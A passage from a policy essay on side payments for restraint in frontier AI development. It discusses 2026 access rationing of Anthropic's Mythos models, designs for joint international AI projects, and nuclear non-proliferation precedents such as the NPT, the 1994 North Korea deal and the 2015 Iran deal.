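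Publishing research supports restraint by removing the advantage of being ahead. It cannot reward restraint directly, because a party that cheats can read the papers as easily as anyone else.

### How companies and governments rationed access in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models were the first prominent case of governments competing for access to a restricted model. The models are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It charged them $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

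The Indian financial firms One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs soon pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos so they could test their own systems, Bloomberg reported in *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Anthropic planned to give British financial institutions access next, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, also wanted to raise the issue, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*.

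When Anthropic proposed to expand the group from about 50 organisations to 120, the White House objected. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* attributes the objection to the danger of misuse and to doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone. When computing power is limited, giving access to a new user may take capacity from an existing one.

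On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, after weeks of work with the US government and others. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but that the EU lost access within days because of a US order on 12 June. The order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some organisations that had been testing the preview kept their access, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos.

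Euronews described the European reaction with the phrase "wake-up call" in the headline of *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). Days later, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models. President Emmanuel Macron of France expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reported that the partners could be countries or companies, and that the scheme was partly meant to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

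The government relaxed its order for American users first, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies on 26 June. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5, which Anthropic said had stronger safeguards, was available worldwide by 1 July. According to Chatham House, OpenAI meanwhile limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

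ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It still did not have access to a newer version, 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

In return for access, Glasswing participants had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the trusted partners would have had to accept conditions of use and oversight that satisfied the United States, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. But none of the reported conditions limited the AI that a recipient could build. Most recipients could not have broken out anyway, and China, whose restraint would matter most, was one of the rivals the scheme was meant to defend against. The restrictions did not require the American companies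 to hold back either. As Chatham House pointed out, restricting a model just before its release does not slow development at the frontier.

The EU spent weeks negotiating for access, which suggests that access can be valuable enough to bargain with. But its value may not last, because on 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A multi-year agreement would need a benefit that stayed scarce for longer, or regular access to something new. Under a pause, a held model would stay scarce only if companies outside the agreement did not match it.

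Revocable access also gives a follower less reason to comply if it thinks it could lose that access even while complying. ENISA lost access to Mythos because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, although it had broken no promise. In the month-24 example, access must be worth 0.43 to a follower that is sure of keeping it while it complies. If the follower sees a one-in-four chance of losing all access for unrelated reasons, the access must be worth about 0.57.

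### Designing access that is both safe and reliable

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, treats safety as a condition of sharing. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Technology transfer and non-proliferation conflict most when the same capability is both useful and dangerous, such as finding flaws in software.

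Different levels of access can ease this conflict. After July 2026, anyone could use Fable 5 with its stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved users. A restraint agreement could offer every party a general-purpose held model and reserve its most dangerous capabilities for agencies with a defensive need and good security. The general-purpose model should still be valuable enough to reward compliance, because a government will not give up its frontier programme for a service that refuses most of its requests.

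Adan and colleagues also describe what countries need before they can benefit, focusing on what they call the Global Majority, broadly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country without reliable electricity, data centres or trained staff gains little from access to a model. Helping to provide these can make access more useful without revealing how to train a stronger model. Teaching hospital staff to use a held model is much less useful for a breakout than delivering chips, though power stations and data centres could also be used for one.

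Wiaterek and Snoeij, two of the framework's contributors, were more sceptical about the politics. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), they warned that sharing can make recipients dependent and that powerful states may use it, like foreign aid, to gain influence. They suggested looking for countries with enough bargaining power to demand better terms, such as India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market. A recipient that controls a market or part of the chip supply chain can respond to an unfair cut-off by restricting access in return, which makes the dependence less one-sided.

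An agreement could also bar the provider's government from deciding whether to cut off access. The provider would run a separate service for each party and suspend it only after inspectors had found a violation. But a government that can give the company orders, as the United States did in June, could override such a rule. Running the service from data centres in several countries would make that harder, but it would also place copies of the weights where another government might seize them.

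## Joint international AI projects

A country that uses a model controlled by another country can lose access overnight, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did in June 2026. In a joint project, several governments would own the model together, divide its earnings and vote on what to build next. Each member's side payment would be a share of a frontier model, so a member that secretly built a better one would be overtaking a project it partly owned.

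### Owning part of the frontier

Suppose a joint project is worth 100 units and country B owns 20 percent of it. B's leaders value every unit equally, and they are considering building a stronger system alone. If they succeed, they get 100 units and the project becomes worthless. If inspectors catch them, they forfeit their share. Building alone is therefore worthwhile only if their chance of success is above 20 percent. A conditional payment of 20 units would deter them just as well, so in this simple case ownership has no advantage over payment.

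A percentage share has the advantage over a fixed payment when AI turns out to be worth more than anyone expected. If AI proved to be worth 1,000 units, the fixed payment would deter B only if B's chance of success were below 2 percent, while a 20 percent share would deter B at any chance up to 20 percent. The negotiators would not have to forecast the value of frontier AI, which nobody can do.

On these assumptions, each member's share must be at least as large as its chance of winning alone. That is possible if the United States and China agree that their chances are 70 and 30 percent. If both are overconfident, no split can satisfy them unless the danger or cost of racing makes up the difference. A government that mainly fears domination would care more about its votes in the project than about its earnings.

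A member that keeps its own frontier programme receives a share of the benefits if the joint project wins the race, and all of them if its own programme does. A joint project therefore reduces the gain from breakout only if it replaces the national programmes.

### Replacing rivals or adding one

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people can. Only one highly secure facility in the world, perhaps in Singapore, would be allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing power. Governments would require cloud providers to refuse larger training runs elsewhere. The facility's researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would stop if they failed. During such a stop, the members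 would in effect be keeping a pause and sharing a held model. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to this. The Baruch Plan, a comparable American proposal for atomic energy in 1946, failed.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a more detailed plan. It calls the project Intelsat for AGI, after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023. Countries that stayed outside but kept to the limit would receive cheap access to models, a share of the equity and a promise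 that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that exceeded it would lose all AI-related trade.

This plan would end the members' national frontier programmes, but it would not slow frontier development. The project would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be, and would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought argues that a developer far ahead of everyone else can stop for a few months at the most dangerous points without being overtaken. That might be safer than a race, but the members would have to trust the project to stop when it should.

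In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, described a "CERN for AI" that would grow from a few companies and countries. Members would first build secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then on making AI more capable. Frontier projects outside it might remain legal at first, and members would monitor them through ordinary intelligence work. The project would therefore start alongside its rivals and replace them only if most of them joined.

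*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) outlined four institutions, including a Frontier AI Collaborative that would mainly spread access to advanced AI. The Collaborative could buy or develop AI for countries that companies neglect, much as Gavi does with vaccines. More speculatively, the paper suggested that it could offer membership to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Membership would then be a side payment, but companies and states at the frontier could continue developing AI as before.

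In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. They proposed that countries outside the United States and China with strong AI sectors pool their computers, researchers and data to build competing frontier models. The plan would give members independence from American and Chinese suppliers but would not require any country to stop developing AI.

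| Design | Members | Control | Results go to | Outside frontier projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states | An international treaty body | All signatories | Banned |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, and others that buy in | Votes by equity, 52% American | Investors, and countries that respect the limit | Members need approval; others lose AI trade if they exceed the limit |
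| CERN for AI | A growing group of companies and countries | Shared, with wider consent for major decisions | The whole world, with tighter limits on the strongest models | Allowed at first |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | Left open | Countries with poor access, and perhaps those that accept safety rules | Allowed |
| 2025 blueprint | Countries other than the US and China | Member states, with appointed managers | Members, probably by licence | Allowed |

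Gan's model of three racing companies gives a rough measure of how much the last column matters. In the model, each company accepts another month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3 percent. Adding a fourth competitor of equal strength would raise that threshold to 12.3 percent, so all four would take more risks. The threshold would fall to 4.3 percent if two of the original three merged, and to 0.25 percent if there were only one developer. Plan A seeks similar caution by limiting all the companies while keeping them separate.

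Europe has begun to add a competitor through a joint laboratory, EFAI. On 2 December 2026, the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced the public-private initiative for "sovereign" European AI research. Seven countries are taking part, and private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will work on frontier models and is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than 1 billion euros, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

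The laboratory is probably too small to make the race much worse. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and the computers for it $10.8 billion. EFAI will get computing time on public machines, but its initial funding would not cover half of one such run. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concluded that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology. According to Leicht's *The Moonshot*, a project that did get close to the frontier would have to survive American coercion and a backlash from its own voters at the same time.

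Such a laboratory could still help sustain restraint if its owners were willing to close it as part of a deal. Forethought listed the threat to build a rival project among the ways allies could persuade the United States to share control. Europe might offer to close its laboratory in exchange for votes in a project that had replaced the American programmes. Such a deal could also encourage other countries to start laboratories in order to be paid for closing them.

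### What the leader gives up

The United States accepted a bargain like this in the 1960s, when it could have built a satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, traces the decision to the Cold War. The American government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing its own network would have earned it less goodwill. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but lacked the technology. They settled for a share of the votes, access to the inventions and a promise to renegotiate.

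Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 based members' votes on their shares of the investment, which depended on expected use. The United States had 60.1 percent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped its votes at 40 percent, ended the American company's control of the system after a transition, and made it easier for members to set up regional networks. By the time Intelsat became a private company in 2001, the American stake was roughly a quarter.

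Intelsat did well commercially and politically. It reached global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. It was less effective at preventing rival projects. The Soviet Union never joined and launched its own network in 1971. Intelsat's members accepted a ban on separate systems while few of them could build one, and relaxed it as their technology improved. In a joint AI project, the members whose restraint matters most can already build their own systems.

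An American government would also be giving up much more today. Under Forethought's 2026 plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries that respect the limit 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. The other investors would pay their part of the costs, but if AI is worth far more than it costs to build, selling them shares at cost would still give away a lot of value.

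For illustration, Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent in a two-country race and 20 percent if only one project advances. With these risks, if the whole prize is worth 100, a 52 percent American share of a single worldwide project is worth 0.8 × 52, or 41.6. Racing is worth 60 times the United States' chance of winning. The United States should therefore join the project if it thinks its chance of winning the race is below 69 percent.

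The calculation changes if China stays outside and keeps racing. The risk then remains at 40 percent, and cooperation with allies would have to almost double the American chance of winning to make up for the lost 48 percent, which is impossible for a country that already has better than even odds. The United States might still join for other reasons that Forethought lists, including a secure supply of chips, foreign researchers who would not work for a purely American project, and the danger of the Netherlands withholding the machines that make advanced chips.

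China's position is the weakest part of the plan. Forethought left China out of the founding group because the United States would probably refuse to include it, and left Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. The plan reserves 10 percent of the project for cooperative countries, with half divided equally and half divided by population. If nearly every country qualified, China would receive about 1 percent of the project for giving up its frontier programme. It could buy more, and it would avoid losing AI trade. But a government that thought it had even a 10 percent chance of winning alone would be unlikely to stop for the free share.

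An exclusive club may be more stable in that it would be harder to threaten. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that other countries could threaten a single leading state with war or a chip embargo to get hold of its model. Those threats would be weaker against a consortium that included the whole chip supply chain. This gives China a reason to worry about the consortium, and perhaps to race harder before it forms.

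### Votes and bills

Intelsat's rules gave the smaller members some influence. On 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members holding another 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so at least one European vote was necessary. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. According to Forethought, members in practice took most decisions unanimously.

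The 2026 plan has a similar rule. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would hold 67 percent of the equity, just enough to meet the voting threshold. But companies that buy equity would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percent, which is just over two-thirds. It would then need only the agreement of five of the other eight founders.

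Starting a new training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve one with its own 52 percent of the vote. The run would have to fall within a general scaling policy, which needs a two-thirds vote. A restraint agreement would instead have to require wide consent to raise the ceiling on scaling but not to lower it.

Brundage warned that where decisions need wide consent, a member with a secret programme could vote to slow the joint project while its own programme caught up. He suggested giving some decisions to people chosen at random. Votes for delay do less harm if the project has already stopped at a held model, because there is little development left to slow.

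ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, shows how expensive shared control can be. The European Union covers about 46 percent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover about 9 percent each. Members contribute mostly components rather than cash, because each wants the work for its own industry. Engineers must then fit together parts from many countries, and a fault or delay in one can hold up the rest. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected first plasma in 2016. The revised plan of 2024 put the start of research operations in 2034 and added about 5 billion euros to the cost.

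ITER's members have mostly tolerated its delays because none of them was about to build a better reactor alone. Members of an AI project would be less patient, because each year of delay would make an independent programme more attractive, particularly if chips kept getting cheaper. A joint project meant to advance AI therefore needs to be quick, while one meant to stop AI from advancing can be as slow as ITER, provided the national programmes stay shut down.

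Restraint would also make a joint project's costs easier to divide. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Forethought wrote that, on current trends, the largest run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A country that promised to pay 9 percent of the cost of each run would not know whether it had promised millions or tens of billions. If the members stopped training new models and kept the one they had, they would pay mainly to run it, and each could pay for its own use.

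### What a departing member can take

The best-known leak from a joint technology project was from Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations with gas centrifuges. From 1972, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor in Amsterdam. The partners shared their designs, and in 1974 the Dutch side asked Khan to help translate German plans for an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

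Pakistan was never a member of Urenco, so no rule about members leaving would have stopped Khan. The partnership had made the theft easier by giving a Dutch firm's employee access to German plans. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, too late to matter, and an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Hausenloy and colleagues would make MAGIC's staff sign secrecy agreements backed by prison terms and bar them from similar work afterwards, but such rules would do little to stop someone whose own government wanted the secrets.

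Khan's theft also gave the world more time than the theft of a model would, because Pakistan needed years to build and run thousands of centrifuges. A country that stole a model's weights could use them as soon as it had suitable chips, and could start improving the model straight away.

Urenco later found a way to share ownership without sharing the designs. When the French company Areva bought half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business in 2006, the governments agreed that Areva's new plant would use the machines as sealed "black boxes". An AI project could do the same by giving members shares, votes and use of the model, but not the weights or training methods.

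The host country is harder to guard against, because it controls the buildings. Forethought would place half of the project's computing power in the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures could stop the United States from taking the finished model. They would be less useful against a host that disabled the switches, kept the chips and hired the engineers to train a new model.

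Brundage suggested dividing the research too, so that no one who left the project would know all of it. He acknowledged that too much internal secrecy could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Inspectors who want to confirm that the project has stopped at a held model need access to information that should be kept from spies.

Gan's equations imply that a follower six months behind a halted leader would need 12 months to catch up, or about 16 if it had given up three-quarters of its computing power. Deterring the follower with less computing power would take about a quarter less monitoring. But a member with all of the project's knowledge would have no gap to close. Closing national programmes therefore makes breakout harder only if the knowledge members gain from the project helps them less than the loss of hardware hinders them.

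Financial penalties for leaving would give members of a joint AI project little additional reason to stay. The United States left ITER's planning in the late 1990s and came back in 2003. ITER's 2006 agreement bars members from leaving for ten years, and a member that leaves later still owes its share of the construction cost. Such a debt is significant for a research budget but would hardly deter a government that expected to win control of frontier AI.

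Brundage proposed building up the project in small steps to avoid a single dangerous moment. One company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go up to 3 percent. Each step could be conditional on enough others taking it. This would make joining safer, but for a long time every member would keep nearly all the hardware it needed for a breakout while learning from the others. The project would begin to restrain members only when they handed over most of their remaining chips, and each would want inspectors to confirm that the others had done so.

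## What past payments for restraint achieved

Governments have been trying to buy restraint since 1946, mostly from countries that might build nuclear weapons. They have paid in reactors, fuel oil, sanctions relief and cash. Some bargains never got past a vote, while others have lasted for decades.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1946, advisers to the US government warned in the Acheson-Lilienthal report that nuclear weapons and nuclear energy required the same industry and technology. A country with a large energy programme would therefore always be close to having a bomb, whatever it had promised. The advisers proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving safer work to national governments.

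The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and barred any country from vetoing them. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and all existing ones destroyed first. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan went no further. Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in 1949.

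Stalin might have refused any terms, but the Baruch Plan's were easy to refuse. His government would have had to open its territory to inspectors and halt its bomb programme while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. In return, it would have received a share in a nuclear energy industry that barely existed.

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN that December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious plan, in which governments would give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency for use in electricity, farming and medicine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Brown (2012), in *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"*, describes its purpose as improving security by reducing countries' incentives to seek nuclear weapons.

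The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower proposed. Suppliers mostly sold reactors and fuel directly to other governments, and the agency carried out inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverted the material to weapons. It also gives technical help, so the same organisation hands out benefits and polices the recipients. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, found it unclear which of the agency's jobs should take priority.

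Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted safeguards. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV, and members able to supply it promised to help. The five countries that had tested weapons before 1967 could keep them and promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

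A benefit gives members of an agreement little reason to keep their promises if outsiders can get it too. For years, a country could buy reactors without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) notes that the United States began only in 1978 to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for exporters, adopted the same requirement in 1992. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998.

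Nuclear weapons have spread far less since the Non-Proliferation Treaty than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. It is unclear how much Article IV, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, contributed to this restraint, because many of the countries that held back also had American or Soviet protection.

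The members have failed to agree on a joint document at three review conferences in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The latest ended on 22 May 2026 after four weeks of talks. Diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the American delegation insisted on a passage faulting Iran. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The two previous conferences broke down over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian power station and a proposed conference on the Middle East.

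Goodman concluded in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that review conferences should stop concentrating on such regional disputes. The lost document would mostly have reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The treaty remains in force without it. But in November, Khotcholava still counted peaceful uses among the unresolved disputes in *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026). The attacks on Iran affect that part of the bargain, because a country that opens its facilities to inspectors may also be revealing targets to its enemies.

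### Whether civil help bought restraint

A payment for restraint can backfire badly, as it did with India. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers did not obtain safeguards on the reactor. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from its fuel and used it in a nuclear device they exploded in May 1974. Their government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada cut off its nuclear help, but India already had the reactor, the trained staff and the plutonium, and Canada could not take them back.

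Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that India's case was part of a wider pattern. He compiled more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and tested whether the recipients later sought weapons. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found a similar link for IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel.

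Part of this link could exist because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. Fuhrmann's measure also counts many agreements that had little result. Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor in the period covered.

Miller looked at countries with power reactors. His main data cover each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, and he checked whether the country began pursuing nuclear weapons the next year. He also compared how often weapons seekers succeeded, how well American intelligence judged their progress, and how often the United States imposed sanctions on them.

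| Outcome | With nuclear power | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Began seeking weapons in a given year, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons seekers that got the bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of seeking weapons spent under American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

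The 0.51 percent in the second row is weak evidence against nuclear power because it represents only four weapons programmes, one of which, Iran's, began while work on its power reactor was suspended. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. Once Miller allowed for that, a country with a reactor operating or under construction had 40 percent higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that could easily be chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Miller found no statistically significant effect of nuclear power in any of his nine main models, and in seven the estimated effect was less proliferation.

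Miller acknowledges that, with so few cases, his study could miss a moderate effect in either direction. His figures make it unlikely that power reactors greatly increase the risk of proliferation, but they don't show that reactors encourage restraint. Most of the help in both studies came without a strict condition, so neither is a clean test of a side payment.

The last two rows of the table suggest why extra capability didn't produce many more bombs. A country with a nuclear power programme buys equipment from foreign firms, employs scientists whom spies can watch and usually accepts safeguards. American intelligence was therefore much less likely to underestimate such a country's weapons work. It was also much more likely to overestimate that work, doing so in 48 percent of assessments, compared with 15 percent for countries without nuclear power. Negotiators of an AI agreement would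 have to account for the risk of overestimates if a false alarm could restart the race.

A nuclear power programme also gives suppliers something to withhold. Miller counted 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes but only 12 that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Taiwan imported over 80 percent of its energy in the 1970s and was counting on American fuel for its new reactors. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials said Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes.

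Sweden had set up its nuclear energy programme partly to make plutonium for bombs. But its reactors used American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have gone against the spirit of its agreement with Washington. The United States also kept enriched uranium cheap, which encouraged Sweden to choose a type of reactor that was less suited to weapons and more dependent on American fuel. This side payment worked largely because Sweden wanted cheap electricity.

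Miller treats these as easy cases, since all three governments were allied to or friendly with the United States. South Korea and Taiwan also stood to lose American protection. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all had nuclear power programmes and built bombs anyway. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities.

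Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. Training and research reactors leave knowledge behind when the supplier withdraws, whereas a country whose power stations need imported fuel can lose that fuel if it breaks its promise. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, went further and argued that civil cooperation can hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons, using Yugoslavia as a case. For AI, the comparison supports offering revocable access to a model the provider keeps, rather than research findings.

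### Why deals come early or late

A government that wants to be paid for restraint has a reason to wait. In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe argue that two sides can make a deal to restrain a nuclear weapons programme only if they would otherwise face a costly conflict. Without that prospect, the state seeking weapons has too little to fear from continuing. They expect deals when a programme is rudimentary or when its opponents believe it is close to success, but rarely in between.

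Suppose a nuclear bomb would be worth 100 units to a state, and sanctions would do it 20 units of harm. While its weapons programme has a 10 percent chance of success, continuing is worth about 10, so the threat of sanctions is enough to make it keep a modest deal. At 50 percent, continuing is worth about 50, so sanctions no longer deter it, but its opponents may not yet be frightened enough to attack. At 90 percent they may well be, and the threat of war can make the state keep a deal. The payment must then be larger, because the state is giving up a programme worth about 90.

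A state that expects a generous offer later will refuse a small one now and keep working on its nuclear programme, so restraint is hard to buy cheaply. Bas and Coe found support for their predictions in past nuclear deals.

Stafford and Trager's model of AI, described earlier, has nearly the opposite pattern, with the Goldilocks effect favouring a laggard a moderate distance behind the leader. The models differ in how deals are enforced. In Stafford and Trager's, either side can punish cheating by returning to the race, which works best when each still fears losing. In Bas and Coe's, opponents punish the state with sanctions or war. If the United States and China would respond to a secret AI programme only by restarting their own, Stafford and Trager's pattern seems the better guide. If they would bomb data centres, a laggard might have reason to keep developing AI until its rivals found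 it worth threatening.

### North Korea, 1994

The deal with North Korea was a late one. When international action began in 1992, IAEA analysts concluded that North Korea had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea then announced it would leave the NPT, and by 1994 the United States was considering an attack on its reactor site at Yongbyon.

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA inspection, and later dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. *Marching Toward a U.S.-North Korea Summit* (2018) lists security guarantees and steps towards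 normal relations among the other promises.

The main payment was due late in the deal, as it should be according to the earlier calculations. The consortium would deliver the key nuclear parts only after inspectors were satisfied about North Korea's past activities. This protected the Americans from paying for nothing, but it left North Korea dependent on continued American goodwill, and the Republicans won control of Congress within weeks of the signing. According to the disarmament group Ploughshares, Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, blamed the long delays that followed on a lack of political will.

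In 1998 members of Congress feared that North Korea was hiding an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. The United States negotiated several inspections of the site and found no evidence of nuclear activity. Martin described American policy in 1999 as at a crossroads between accommodation and confrontation in *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool*.

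The oil arrived, though often late. Builders poured the first concrete for a reactor only in 2002, a year before the target date for finishing it. By then American officials had intelligence that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make bomb material. They confronted its government that October, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon and left the NPT. Work on the reactors stopped in 2003, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

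Many American analysts later dismissed the agreement with North Korea as appeasement bound to fail, as Lawrence (2020) recounts in *Normalization by Other Means*. The think tank CNAS (2019) disagreed, pointing out that the deal froze plutonium production for eight years and that North Korea began secret enrichment after the United States had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judged that without the deal, North Korea would almost certainly have a larger and more dangerous nuclear programme.

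The freeze is their strongest evidence. North Korea never finished two larger reactors it had been building, which by common estimates could have made enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. It is harder to say whether prompt delivery would have prevented the enrichment work. A government that wanted a bomb in reserve might have cheated anyway, and the agreement gave it a reason to choose enrichment, which inspectors at Yongbyon couldn't see.

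### Iran, 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, with the European Union taking part, to limit its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. For 15 years, Iran would hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, a cut of about 97 percent, and enrich no further than 3.67 percent, well below weapons grade. For ten years, it would enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. It would also rebuild a reactor so that it could not easily produce weapons plutonium, and give inspectors much more access.

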